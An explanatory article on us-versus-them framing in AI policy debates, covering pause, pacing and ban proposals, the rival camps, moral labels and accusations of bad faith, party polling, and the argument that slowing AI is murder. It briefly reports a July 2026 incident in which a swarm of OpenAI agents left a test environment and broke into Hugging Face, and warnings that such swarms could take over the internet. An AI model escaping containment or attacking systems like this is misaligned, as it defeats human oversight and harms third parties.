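# Us-versus-Them Framing in AI Policy Debates: Moral Labels, Accusations of Bad Faith and Arguing about a Pause

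## What is being argued about, and what do the sides call each other?

Us-versus-them framing in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy means treating a disagreement over how fast companies should develop AI as a conflict between decent people and wicked, foolish or dishonest ones. Some researchers, executives and politicians think that AI systems more capable than today's could cause disasters as large as human extinction, and they want companies or governments to slow the work down. Others expect a slowdown to cause deaths by delaying medical progress, or to let China take the lead. A third group thinks the other two overrate the technology. Since 2023, people in this argument have called the results of delay a form of murder, safety campaigners a cult, and one researcher's resignation a public-relations operation.

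The dispute is about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as any that exist at the time. In March 2023 the standard of comparison was OpenAI's GPT-4. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi's *AI #195* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, from its rival Anthropic, among the new releases. To train such a model, engineers feed text and other data through a very large neural network on thousands of chips, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. This first stage of training, called pretraining, costs more and takes longer than any other (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Many proposals to slow AI target training, partly because a rule would have to bind only the few companies that can afford to train frontier models.

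### Pause, pacing, ban and ordinary regulation

"Slowdown" here means any deliberate reduction in the speed of frontier development. It covers three proposals, all of which people often confuse with ordinary regulation.

A pause is a halt to training AI systems above some level of capability, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request did not cover AI research as a whole or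 products already on the market.

Pacing means continuing development, but more slowly than is possible, so that safeguards can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". One of his later suggestions, as UA.News describes it, would bar a company for about 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more powerful new model to improve later models. Training would continue, but the loop in which each model helps build the next would slow.

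In this debate, a ban usually means a prohibition on superintelligence, or AI more intelligent than humans in all domains. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, with about 134,000 signatures, asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a permanent ban. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the effect of either ban on today's companies depends on which systems the law covers. That is hard to settle because, as the journalist Singal points out in *Will AI Kill You?*, "superintelligence" has no precise definition.

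Ordinary regulation governs how companies build and sell AI without setting how fast they may develop it. It includes audits, risk assessments, incident reports and liability for harm. The 2023 letter asked for much of this as well as a pause. Regulation can still slow a company as a side effect, and some opponents object for that reason or because small firms cannot afford to comply.

These distinctions matter because a speaker can attack one proposal while the opponent is defending another. At a DealBook panel, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause on frontier training, and Max Hodak, who founded a brain-implant company, said a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 21 November 2026). Hodak's objection is strongest against a permanent, worldwide ban, which somebody would have to enforce in every data centre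 indefinitely. It is weaker against a halt of some months by a handful of companies, although a pause with no end date would raise much of the same problem. Safety advocates can make the opposite mistake by answering a complaint about a pause with a defence of audits.

The vocabulary makes this easy. In March 2023 Fortune (2023) filed its report on the six-month pause under the words "6 month ban".

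### The camps

In September 2026, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorted participants into factions by what they want and what they believe about the technology. The table includes most of these factions, with one representative of each.

| Camp | What its members claim | One holder |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | AI will raise living standards and advance medicine, so companies should build it as fast as possible with few limits | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist |
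| Tech right | The United States has to win the AI race, and regulation would let China overtake it | David Sacks, former White House AI adviser |
| Safety advocates | Very capable AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results, so society should limit it | Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist |
| Effective altruists | Donors should do as much good as they can, and preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best uses of money | Holden Karnofsky, who founded the funder Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic |
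| AI ethics | Bias, surveillance and exploited labour are happening now and deserve attention before hypothetical disasters | Timnit Gebru, computer scientist |
| AI as normal technology | AI is powerful but ordinary, and neither utopia nor doom is a good guide to it | Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist |
| Populist right | AI companies threaten jobs, children and traditional values, and have too much political power | Steve Bannon, former strategist to Donald Trump |

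The boundaries between the sides are loose. Safety advocates disagree about the remedy. Hendrycks wants a pause, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks nobody should build superintelligence at all. Amodei is harder to place. He runs a company that trains frontier models and he rejects a pause, yet eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists him among the "doomers", and Texas Public Radio associates him with effective altruism. AFP used "doomers" as one of its own headings, which suggests that a word that began as mockery has entered ordinary news writing.

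### From the open letter to December 2026

The Future of Life Institute's letter, dated 22 March 2023, collected 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no major laboratory stopped training. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* recorded objections from several directions that March. The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, and thought that government pauses would be anti-competitive and bad innovation policy. Daniel Castro, of an industry-funded think tank, warned that China would gain an advantage. Emily Bender, a linguist and a prominent critic of AI companies, called the letter "dripping with #AIHype". Her camp thought it exaggerated what language models could do and drew attention from the harm they were already causing. The letter's opponents therefore included people who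 distrusted the industry at least as much as the signatories did.

On 16 October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long essay against limits on technology. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, listened to him and that he would attend Schumer's next forum on AI. The essay's list of enemies, which 404 Media reproduced, includes "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Andreessen also wrote that the enemies were bad ideas and not bad people, a qualification that much of the later argument has dropped.

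The dispute reached a far larger public in September 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The next day Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

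Coxon's thread became famous for its alarm, but he also compared the two firms in it. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes passages in which he said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them and raced anyway because it believed someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He called that belief a "hubristic gamble". He was hopeful about pacing agreements between American laboratories but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He thought preventing one might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which is closer to a pause in the terms used above. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend), replied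 publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

Critics turned to how the announcement had spread. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), the conservative site Townhall pointed to an exclusive in the *Wall Street Journal*, three AI-safety advocates who reposted the thread within fifteen minutes, and a $20,000 scholarship Coxon had received in 2022 from a foundation that also funds safety work. It said he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months. Asked on television whether he had worked with third parties, Coxon answered "Not at all." Townhall conceded that none of its points necessarily disproved what he had said about AI.

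Four days after the resignation, on 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and within six to twelve months a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei was unsympathetic to the 2023 letter. He argued that a pause had made little sense then because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

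Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised evaluators of his own. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Governments were less receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese development. Alberto also found that commentators' reactions ranged from calling the plan a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing to complaining that pacing was nowhere near enough.

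The listing came on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five elements for American legislation. Three are familiar kinds of regulation (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators), and two would limit speed directly. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believed safe development is possible. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, while continuing smaller-scale research. UA.News headlined this as a "six-week pause". The headline is defensible, since one company did temporarily halt one kind of training, but this was much narrower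 than the industry-wide halt Amodei rejected. A few hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans, which would loosen as safety methods improve. They did not explain what part governments would play.

### Four kinds of label

Two terms help sort what the camps call each other. A moral label is a word that condemns a person or group as wicked, rather than disputing what they claim. An accusation of bad faith is a claim that opponents don't believe what they say, or say it for a hidden purpose. Suppose the residents of a street meet to discuss speed bumps. "Child-killer" is a moral label, and "You only want the bumps because they'll raise the price of your house" is an accusation of bad faith. "Your accident figures are out of date" is neither, because it only disputes a claim. A moral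 label or an accusation of bad faith may be deserved, so using these terms for a remark does not imply that it is true or false.

In the AI debate the labels fall into four rough kinds, according to the fault they allege.

- Crime. "Murderer" is the plainest case. The dated example is Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023, in which, as Fortune (2023) quotes it, deaths that AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".
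- Political enemy. "Communist" and "traitor" place an opponent outside the nation or on the side of its adversaries. A US Defense Department post of September 2026, which Texas Public Radio quotes, read "Americanism, not effective altruism". It used neither word, but it set a charitable movement against the country.
- Irrationality. "Cult" and "doomer" allege that opponents cannot think straight. On 9 September 2026 Nathan Halberstadt wrote on X that Coxon came from one of the most extreme parts of the "EA cult", EA being effective altruism.
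- Dishonesty. A "shill" praises or attacks something for hidden pay, and a "psyop", short for psychological operation, is a covert campaign to sway the public. Parker Thayer, a researcher at the Capital Research Center, made a charge of this kind on the same day, when he wrote that Coxon's post looked like the start of a "PR operation" to win support for regulation.

The last two examples concern the same man on the same day, but they are in tension. Calling him a member of a cult implies that he believes what he says, while calling him the front for a public-relations operation suggests that he may not, which is most of what makes the second charge hurtful. Both could be true if cynical organisers were using a sincere believer, but that is a separate claim and would need its own evidence. The two kinds of accusation also call for different replies. Someone accused of irrationality can point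 to the quality of their argument, but this does little to answer a charge of dishonesty, because a good liar would also argue well.

Labels of irrationality are the least clearly moral of the four, since they portray opponents as foolish more than wicked. People can still use them instead of answering an argument. Singal, who discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes, calls one version the "Weirdo Argument", in which listeners discount safety advocates' claims about AI because many of the advocates belong to subcultures with unusual habits, even though those habits have no bearing on the claims.

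AI developers attract labels as well. AFP reports that critics call Amodei's stance hypocritical because his company builds the technology he warns about, and Coxon accuses two companies of recklessness with the phrase "gambling with our lives". A newer word, "handoverism", spread in late 2026 as a label for the view that humanity should let AI systems take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi applies it to the plans of Anthropic and other laboratories, and notes that Jan Leike disavows the idea. The word is unfriendly, but it describes a position that people can hold or deny, so the two sides can argue about whether it fits.

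### Two kinds of polarisation

People often say that labels like these polarise a debate. This can mean that the camps come to dislike and distrust each other (affective polarisation), or that opinions on the question itself move towards opposite ends (issue polarisation).

Affective polarisation and issue polarisation can each happen without the other. Suppose half the street wanted one speed bump and half wanted two. There is only affective polarisation if, a year later, nobody has changed their mind but the two groups no longer speak. There is only issue polarisation if half the residents have come to want the road closed to cars and half want no speed limit at all, but they still water each other's plants.

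In the autumn of 2026, the sides may have been divided more by hostility than by policy, at least among the people in the headlines. Amodei, who thought a pause pointless in 2023, came to favour a slower pace, and Altman agreed with him. The heads of two leading laboratories thus moved some way towards the safety advocates in the same week that others were writing about a cult. But a few executives and a few posts on X are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. To find out which way a population has moved, researchers have to ask people both what they want done about AI and what they think of those who disagree.

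## Are there only two sides, and do they follow the political parties?

The table above has seven camps, yet people arguing about AI usually talk as though there were two. In 2023 the two were often researchers who study harm AI already causes and researchers who fear a future catastrophe. By late 2026 they were more often supporters and opponents of a slowdown. The two sides would find it much harder to talk to each other if either division came to match party membership, because voters could then settle a question about AI by checking their party's position.

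### Beliefs that need not go together

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe stereotypes of the two research camps in order to challenge them. They capitalize the names, Ethics and Alignment, as a reminder that these are caricatures. In the Ethics stereotype, researchers care about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers. They trace these problems to society, regard the excitement about AI as hype, hold developers responsible for what they build, and reject effective altruism. In the Alignment stereotype, researchers care about human extinction and treat the danger as a technical problem. They think the excitement is justified, believe that competition between firms and countries leaves developers with limited control, and are motivated by effective altruism.

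Each side is assigned five beliefs, and few of them depend on each other. Someone can think language models are overrated and still want a law against superintelligence as a precaution. Someone else can expect AI to transform the economy within five years and worry mainly about who will lose their job. Bristow and colleagues list many more questions that divide people, such as whether AI companies hold an undemocratic amount of power and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous. The answers may correlate with the camps, but many people hold combinations that neither stereotype describes. One example is *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. It gives little credence to the idea that AI might act on motives of its own and treats numerical forecasts of catastrophe with distrust. It also calls on governments and developers to deal with the serious harm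 that criminals and hostile states could do with the technology.

Some of the differences are real. According to Bristow and colleagues, the deepest is over how likely it is that anyone will build an AI agent that people can't control. Researchers near the Alignment end think this will eventually be possible, while those near the Ethics end think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Many other disagreements follow from this one, including how to divide research money and whether to assume that people who warn of rogue AI are acting in good faith. To someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, a well-paid expert who warns about it seems either foolish or dishonest.

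The two groups also agree that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same rules.

Political scientists call it ideological sorting when opinions are squeezed into exclusive groups. On the street that was arguing about speed bumps, you could work out a neighbour's view of the street lights, the bins and the new school from their view of the bumps. Bristow and colleagues give several reasons why this breeds distrust. Stereotyping becomes easier, since one opinion seems to reveal all the others. There are also fewer "surprising validators", people whose agreement with the other side carries weight because nobody expected it. Sorting also weakens a majority's reason to treat minorities decently, because when opinions are less sorted, the majority on any one question is likely to include some members of every minority.

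They make five proposals. Governments can assign separate dangers to separate teams, so that the two kinds of work don't compete for the same team's time. Researchers from both groups can work together on narrow causes, such as limits on sexual deepfakes made without consent. They can also test disputed claims empirically, sometimes in studies that opponents design together. Individuals can act as surprising validators by saying publicly when the other side is right. Finally, citizens' assemblies and similar bodies can give the public a say. These proposals are reasonable, but the paper gives only examples of each and no measurements showing that any of them reduced hostility. The authors also acknowledge that some researchers reject the idea of building bridges. The subject was sensitive enough that the authors thanked no reviewer by name and withheld several references to protect individuals.

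### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering. A week later a *Washington Post* article quoted critics who thought such claims sounded more like religion than research. The researchers being criticized complained that their critics used pejoratives in place of arguments. Some of them said that working only on algorithmic bias might be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

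Behind the insults, people who study present harms had a serious worry that talk of extinction was taking up limited attention and money. They also thought such talk helped AI companies. A firm that warns of extinction makes its product sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff, and it can ask for rules on hypothetical systems while avoiding rules on copyright and surveillance. Bristow and colleagues accept that companies benefit in these ways. Some researchers in the Ethics group want the other side to acknowledge the benefit whether or not the danger is real. That is a fair request, but if companies benefit either way, the benefit is not evidence against the danger.

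If talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, those who have just read about extinction should care less about bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about harm already happening, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing quality would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, how likely those harms are, and how much they would matter.

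The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and it rose slightly in the first experiment. In the second, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Its participants also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than extinction, whatever they had read.

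So a few frightening headlines do not seem to make people stop caring about bias or jobs. That answers a common version of the complaint, but not the version about money and official time. A legislator who spends a session on superintelligence has less time left for hiring algorithms, and a foundation that funds work on one has less money for the other. Reading five headlines involves no such trade-off, so settling this question would take data on budgets and legislative calendars. The experiments also date from February to June 2024, long before the agents' attack on Hugging Face, and people may react differently to a danger that has been in the news for months.

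### Accelerationists and safety advocates on one list

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group that included people from both of the old research camps published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories of the three-sentence statement write that Anthropic warns recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better ones) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its own pledges and lobbying for rules that serve it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power.

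The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signatories. Many are safety advocates, including Dan Hendrycks, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos", also signed. So did Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence. Émile P. Torres signed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". TESCREAL is critics' acronym for a set of movements, including effective altruism, that they regard as one flawed ideology at the root of the fear of extinction. Torres therefore signed alongside people whose worldview Torres campaigns against. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition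 "disagree on almost everything".

Accounts differ on who brought them together. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) reports that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the statement, while the centre's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says the centre "joined" a coalition. The contact addresses on the statement's site belong to the centre, which supports Constantin's account.

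Constantin lists three charges that the centre makes against Anthropic: it warns about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as an advantage, it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* supports the first two. Anthropic's share filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude models helps to build the next, and in February the company removed its promise to stop development unilaterally if safety measures were inadequate. Mint reports the third charge, about bills in California and New York, as the centre's allegation. The coalition is very broad, but its language can still be impolite. The claim that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety as a tool of persuasion is an accusation of bad faith, and the title adds a moral label by punning on "misanthrope", someone who hates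 humanity. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

Amodei had answered a similar attack that autumn, in an exchange Zvi follows in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The critic Nathan Calvin listed reasons to doubt the company, including the abandoned commitments and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had backed California's AI safety bill SB 53, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the Defense Department, and refused to sell to companies based in China. He pointed out that anyone could imagine an ulterior motive for each of these decisions. Zvi thinks several of them were big sacrifices for Anthropic, and that a company can be better than all the alternatives and still not good enough. In his view, a reader's verdict depends on how hard the safety problem is. If careful engineering by people who care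 can solve it, Anthropic looks good. If the problem is much harder than that, the outlook is grim whichever company leads. Neither Calvin's list nor Amodei's addresses how hard the problem is.

Opponents of slowdown tend to reduce the debate to two sides again. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* attributes the statement to "a group of prominent AI doomers" and divides them into those who want Anthropic in charge and those who want the race stopped. The label "doomer" fits Hendrycks and Soares but not Verdon. Dossier makes a better point when it argues that both groups would hand decisions about AI to a small central authority. It cites a proposal from Soares's institute for an international agreement that would gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor their use. An accelerationist like Verdon can object to that proposal and to Anthropic's ambitions on the same grounds,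 which may be why his signature is less odd than it looks.

The companies are not all on one side either. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

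### What Democrats and Republicans want

Activists and executives number a few hundred. For voters, six American surveys give a rough picture of party sorting, the process by which views on an issue come to match party membership. The oldest is a July 2024 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, included in *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Fox News (2026) polled voters in mid-May 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters taken on 15 and 16 September, a week after Coxon resigned.

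Three more surveys appeared in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state between 7 and 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026).

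| Date | Source | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Public Citizen | A "careful, controlled approach" is better than moving as fast as possible | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| May 2026 | Fox News | Protecting the public interest should be the priority | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
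| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| October 2026 | The Pulse of NH | There is a high risk that AI leads to human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| October 2026 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | Government should do more to regulate AI (Georgia only) | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

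The last column can't show whether the parties are moving apart, because each row reports a different question. The 2024 question defined the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people of any party would oppose. Choosing safety over innovation is nearly as easy, since respondents give up nothing by doing so. The Georgia question set government regulation against companies regulating themselves, and Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the size of government long before language models existed. In these polls, Republicans are less worried than Democrats on every question except the first, though many Republicans are worried too.

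The share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast seems to have barely changed during 2026 despite months of alarming news, perhaps because it was already so large. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a survey of 17 to 23 February in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The October figures from AP and NORC were 64% "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The two polls aren't strictly comparable because Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults between February and March whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Nearly two-thirds said too little, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

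Democrats and Republicans disagree more clearly when a question mentions other countries. In May, about six in ten Democrats told Fox News that the United States should coordinate AI rules with other nations, while about six in ten Republicans preferred that it act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split over whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over China. This is a problem for advocates of a pause, even though caution in general has broad support. A pause that includes China needs the international coordination that most Republicans in the Fox News poll rejected, and a pause without China could lose the lead that Trump's voters want to keep.

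Neither party has a consistent lead with voters on AI yet. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, Democrats led by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* reports that Republicans had a small edge in a *New York Times*/Siena poll in mid-September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant lead for Democrats. About four in ten respondents in the AP and NORC poll trusted neither party.

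All these questions measure support, meaning the answers people choose when a pollster asks them about AI. They don't measure salience, which is how much the issue matters to people without prompting and whether it could change their vote. Support can be high even when salience is low. About eight in ten adults told AP and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but people can call many goals important when they don't have to choose between AI and other concerns, such as their rent. *Trump and AI* contains an indirect sign of low salience. Hardly any Republicans were unsure whether they approved of Trump's performance as president, but 42% were unsure about his handling of AI. Only 10% of Democrats were unsure about it, though that may be because people who already disapprove of a president readily disapprove of his individual policies.

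These questions also don't measure affective polarisation, or dislike of people on the other side. A pollster would have to ask separately whether a Republican who thinks AI is developing at about the right speed dislikes a neighbour who wants a pause.

### Leaders, cues and the test of September 2026

Politicians have not divided neatly by party. Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the populist right, both oppose the AI companies. They agree more on whom to oppose than on what to do, but similar pairs have repeatedly signed the same documents. Bannon signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Joe Allen, who has covered technology for Bannon's programme *War Room*. Such people are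 surprising validators in the sense that Bristow and colleagues describe. Such a coalition holds together most easily while it opposes something. Drafting a law would force its members to decide how much power to give a federal agency, a question on which left and right have rarely agreed.

It could also disappear if party leaders took clear and opposite positions. A party cue is a signal from a leader about what people like you think. Most voters have no time to study climate models or virology, so following a trusted politician is a sensible shortcut, but it can turn a person's answer to a technical question into a sign of which party they belong to. Bristow and colleagues write that this kind of division weakened the collective response to climate change and COVID-19.

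Opinion on climate change took decades to divide along party lines. As late as 2008, the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, campaigned on a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. Within a few years most leading Republicans opposed the idea, and party became one of the best predictors of an American's views on warming. Opinion on COVID-19 divided within weeks. In April 2020 Trump announced federal advice to wear face coverings and added that he would not wear one himself, and masks soon became a sign of political allegiance. Cues from party leaders were only part of the cause in both cases. Leaders also follow their voters, and the first wave of the virus hit Democratic cities hardest, so supporters of the two parties had different experiences of it.

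Trump gave Republicans a similar cue on AI in September 2026, when he called the backlash a Democratic hoax. *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) compares this claim with polling from the same week in which 47% of Republicans opposed new data centres, which makes it hard to describe the opposition as purely Democratic. At the end of the month, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, several of whom had been asking for a slower pace. A loyal Republican looking for the party line could then have found support either for dismissing concerns about AI or for taking them seriously.

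The available figures can't settle whether Republican opinion moved, because none of them come from asking comparable samples of Republicans the same question before and after. In the Georgia poll of October, 47% of Republicans opposed more data centres, the same share as in September's polling, but one state's voters are not comparable to the earlier sample. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) did repeat its question, and found that AI became more popular among Americans in the weeks after Coxon and Amodei issued their warnings. In September 42% viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, compared with 46% and 45% on 1 to 5 October. Republicans were more favourable than average in October, which could mean that they followed Trump, but they could equally have been more favourable all along.

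There is better evidence of partisanship on a related question, whether the government can regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more doubtful of this than Republicans, a reversal of the earlier pattern. The most likely reason is that people trust regulators less when the other party appoints them. If so, a Democrat can be keener than a Republican on much stricter AI rules, yet have less faith in the administration that would enforce them.

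Opinions on AI also differ by age. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI became less favorable in 2026 after two years of improvement, and that young adults' attitudes changed the most. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. This 12-point gap is not much smaller than the 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, and it appears in both parties.

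The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) breaks its results down by party. The centre asked its question about regulation twice before Trump's remark, in February and March and again in June and July. If it asks the question again in the same words, it could directly measure any change among Republicans.

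## Is it murder to slow AI down, or to build it?

Most labels in this debate come without an argument, but people on both sides give reasons for using "murder" or something close to it. Some say a slowdown will kill people whom AI could have saved, while others say developing AI may kill people who would otherwise have lived.

### The charge against a slowdown

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths "preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder". He says that AI can save lives "if we let it" and can fix scores of common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", but he doesn't estimate how many lives it could save, or when. He accuses nobody by name and says his enemies are ideas, not people. But only people commit murder, so readers will naturally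 take him to mean whoever slowed the AI down. 404 Media saw in his language the accelerationist picture of a battle between good accelerationists and evil "decels".

The argument has four steps:

1. AI will save people who would otherwise die.
2. A slowdown will delay the AI that would save them.
3. Some people will therefore die who would have lived.
4. Causing deaths in this way is murder.

Few people deny that AI will save some lives, but people disagree about how many and how soon. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases, and he argues for developing one fairly quickly. But he doubts that systems just short of superintelligence will cut death rates soon, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. If trials are the bottleneck, pausing training for a year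 might delay cures by much less than a year, since drugs that AI had already suggested would still be waiting for trials.

How much a slowdown delays medicine also depends on what it stops. Fortune responded to the manifesto by asking whether anyone was "seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine". The Future of Life Institute's letter did not call for that, since hospitals could have kept using the tools they had. No major laboratory complied with the letter, so it caused no deaths even by Andreessen's reasoning. An accelerationist can reply that frontier models may become the best medical researchers, in which case nobody could halt their development without also delaying medicine. This is a strong reply to a ban lasting decades, but a weaker one to a six-month halt.

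### The charge against developers

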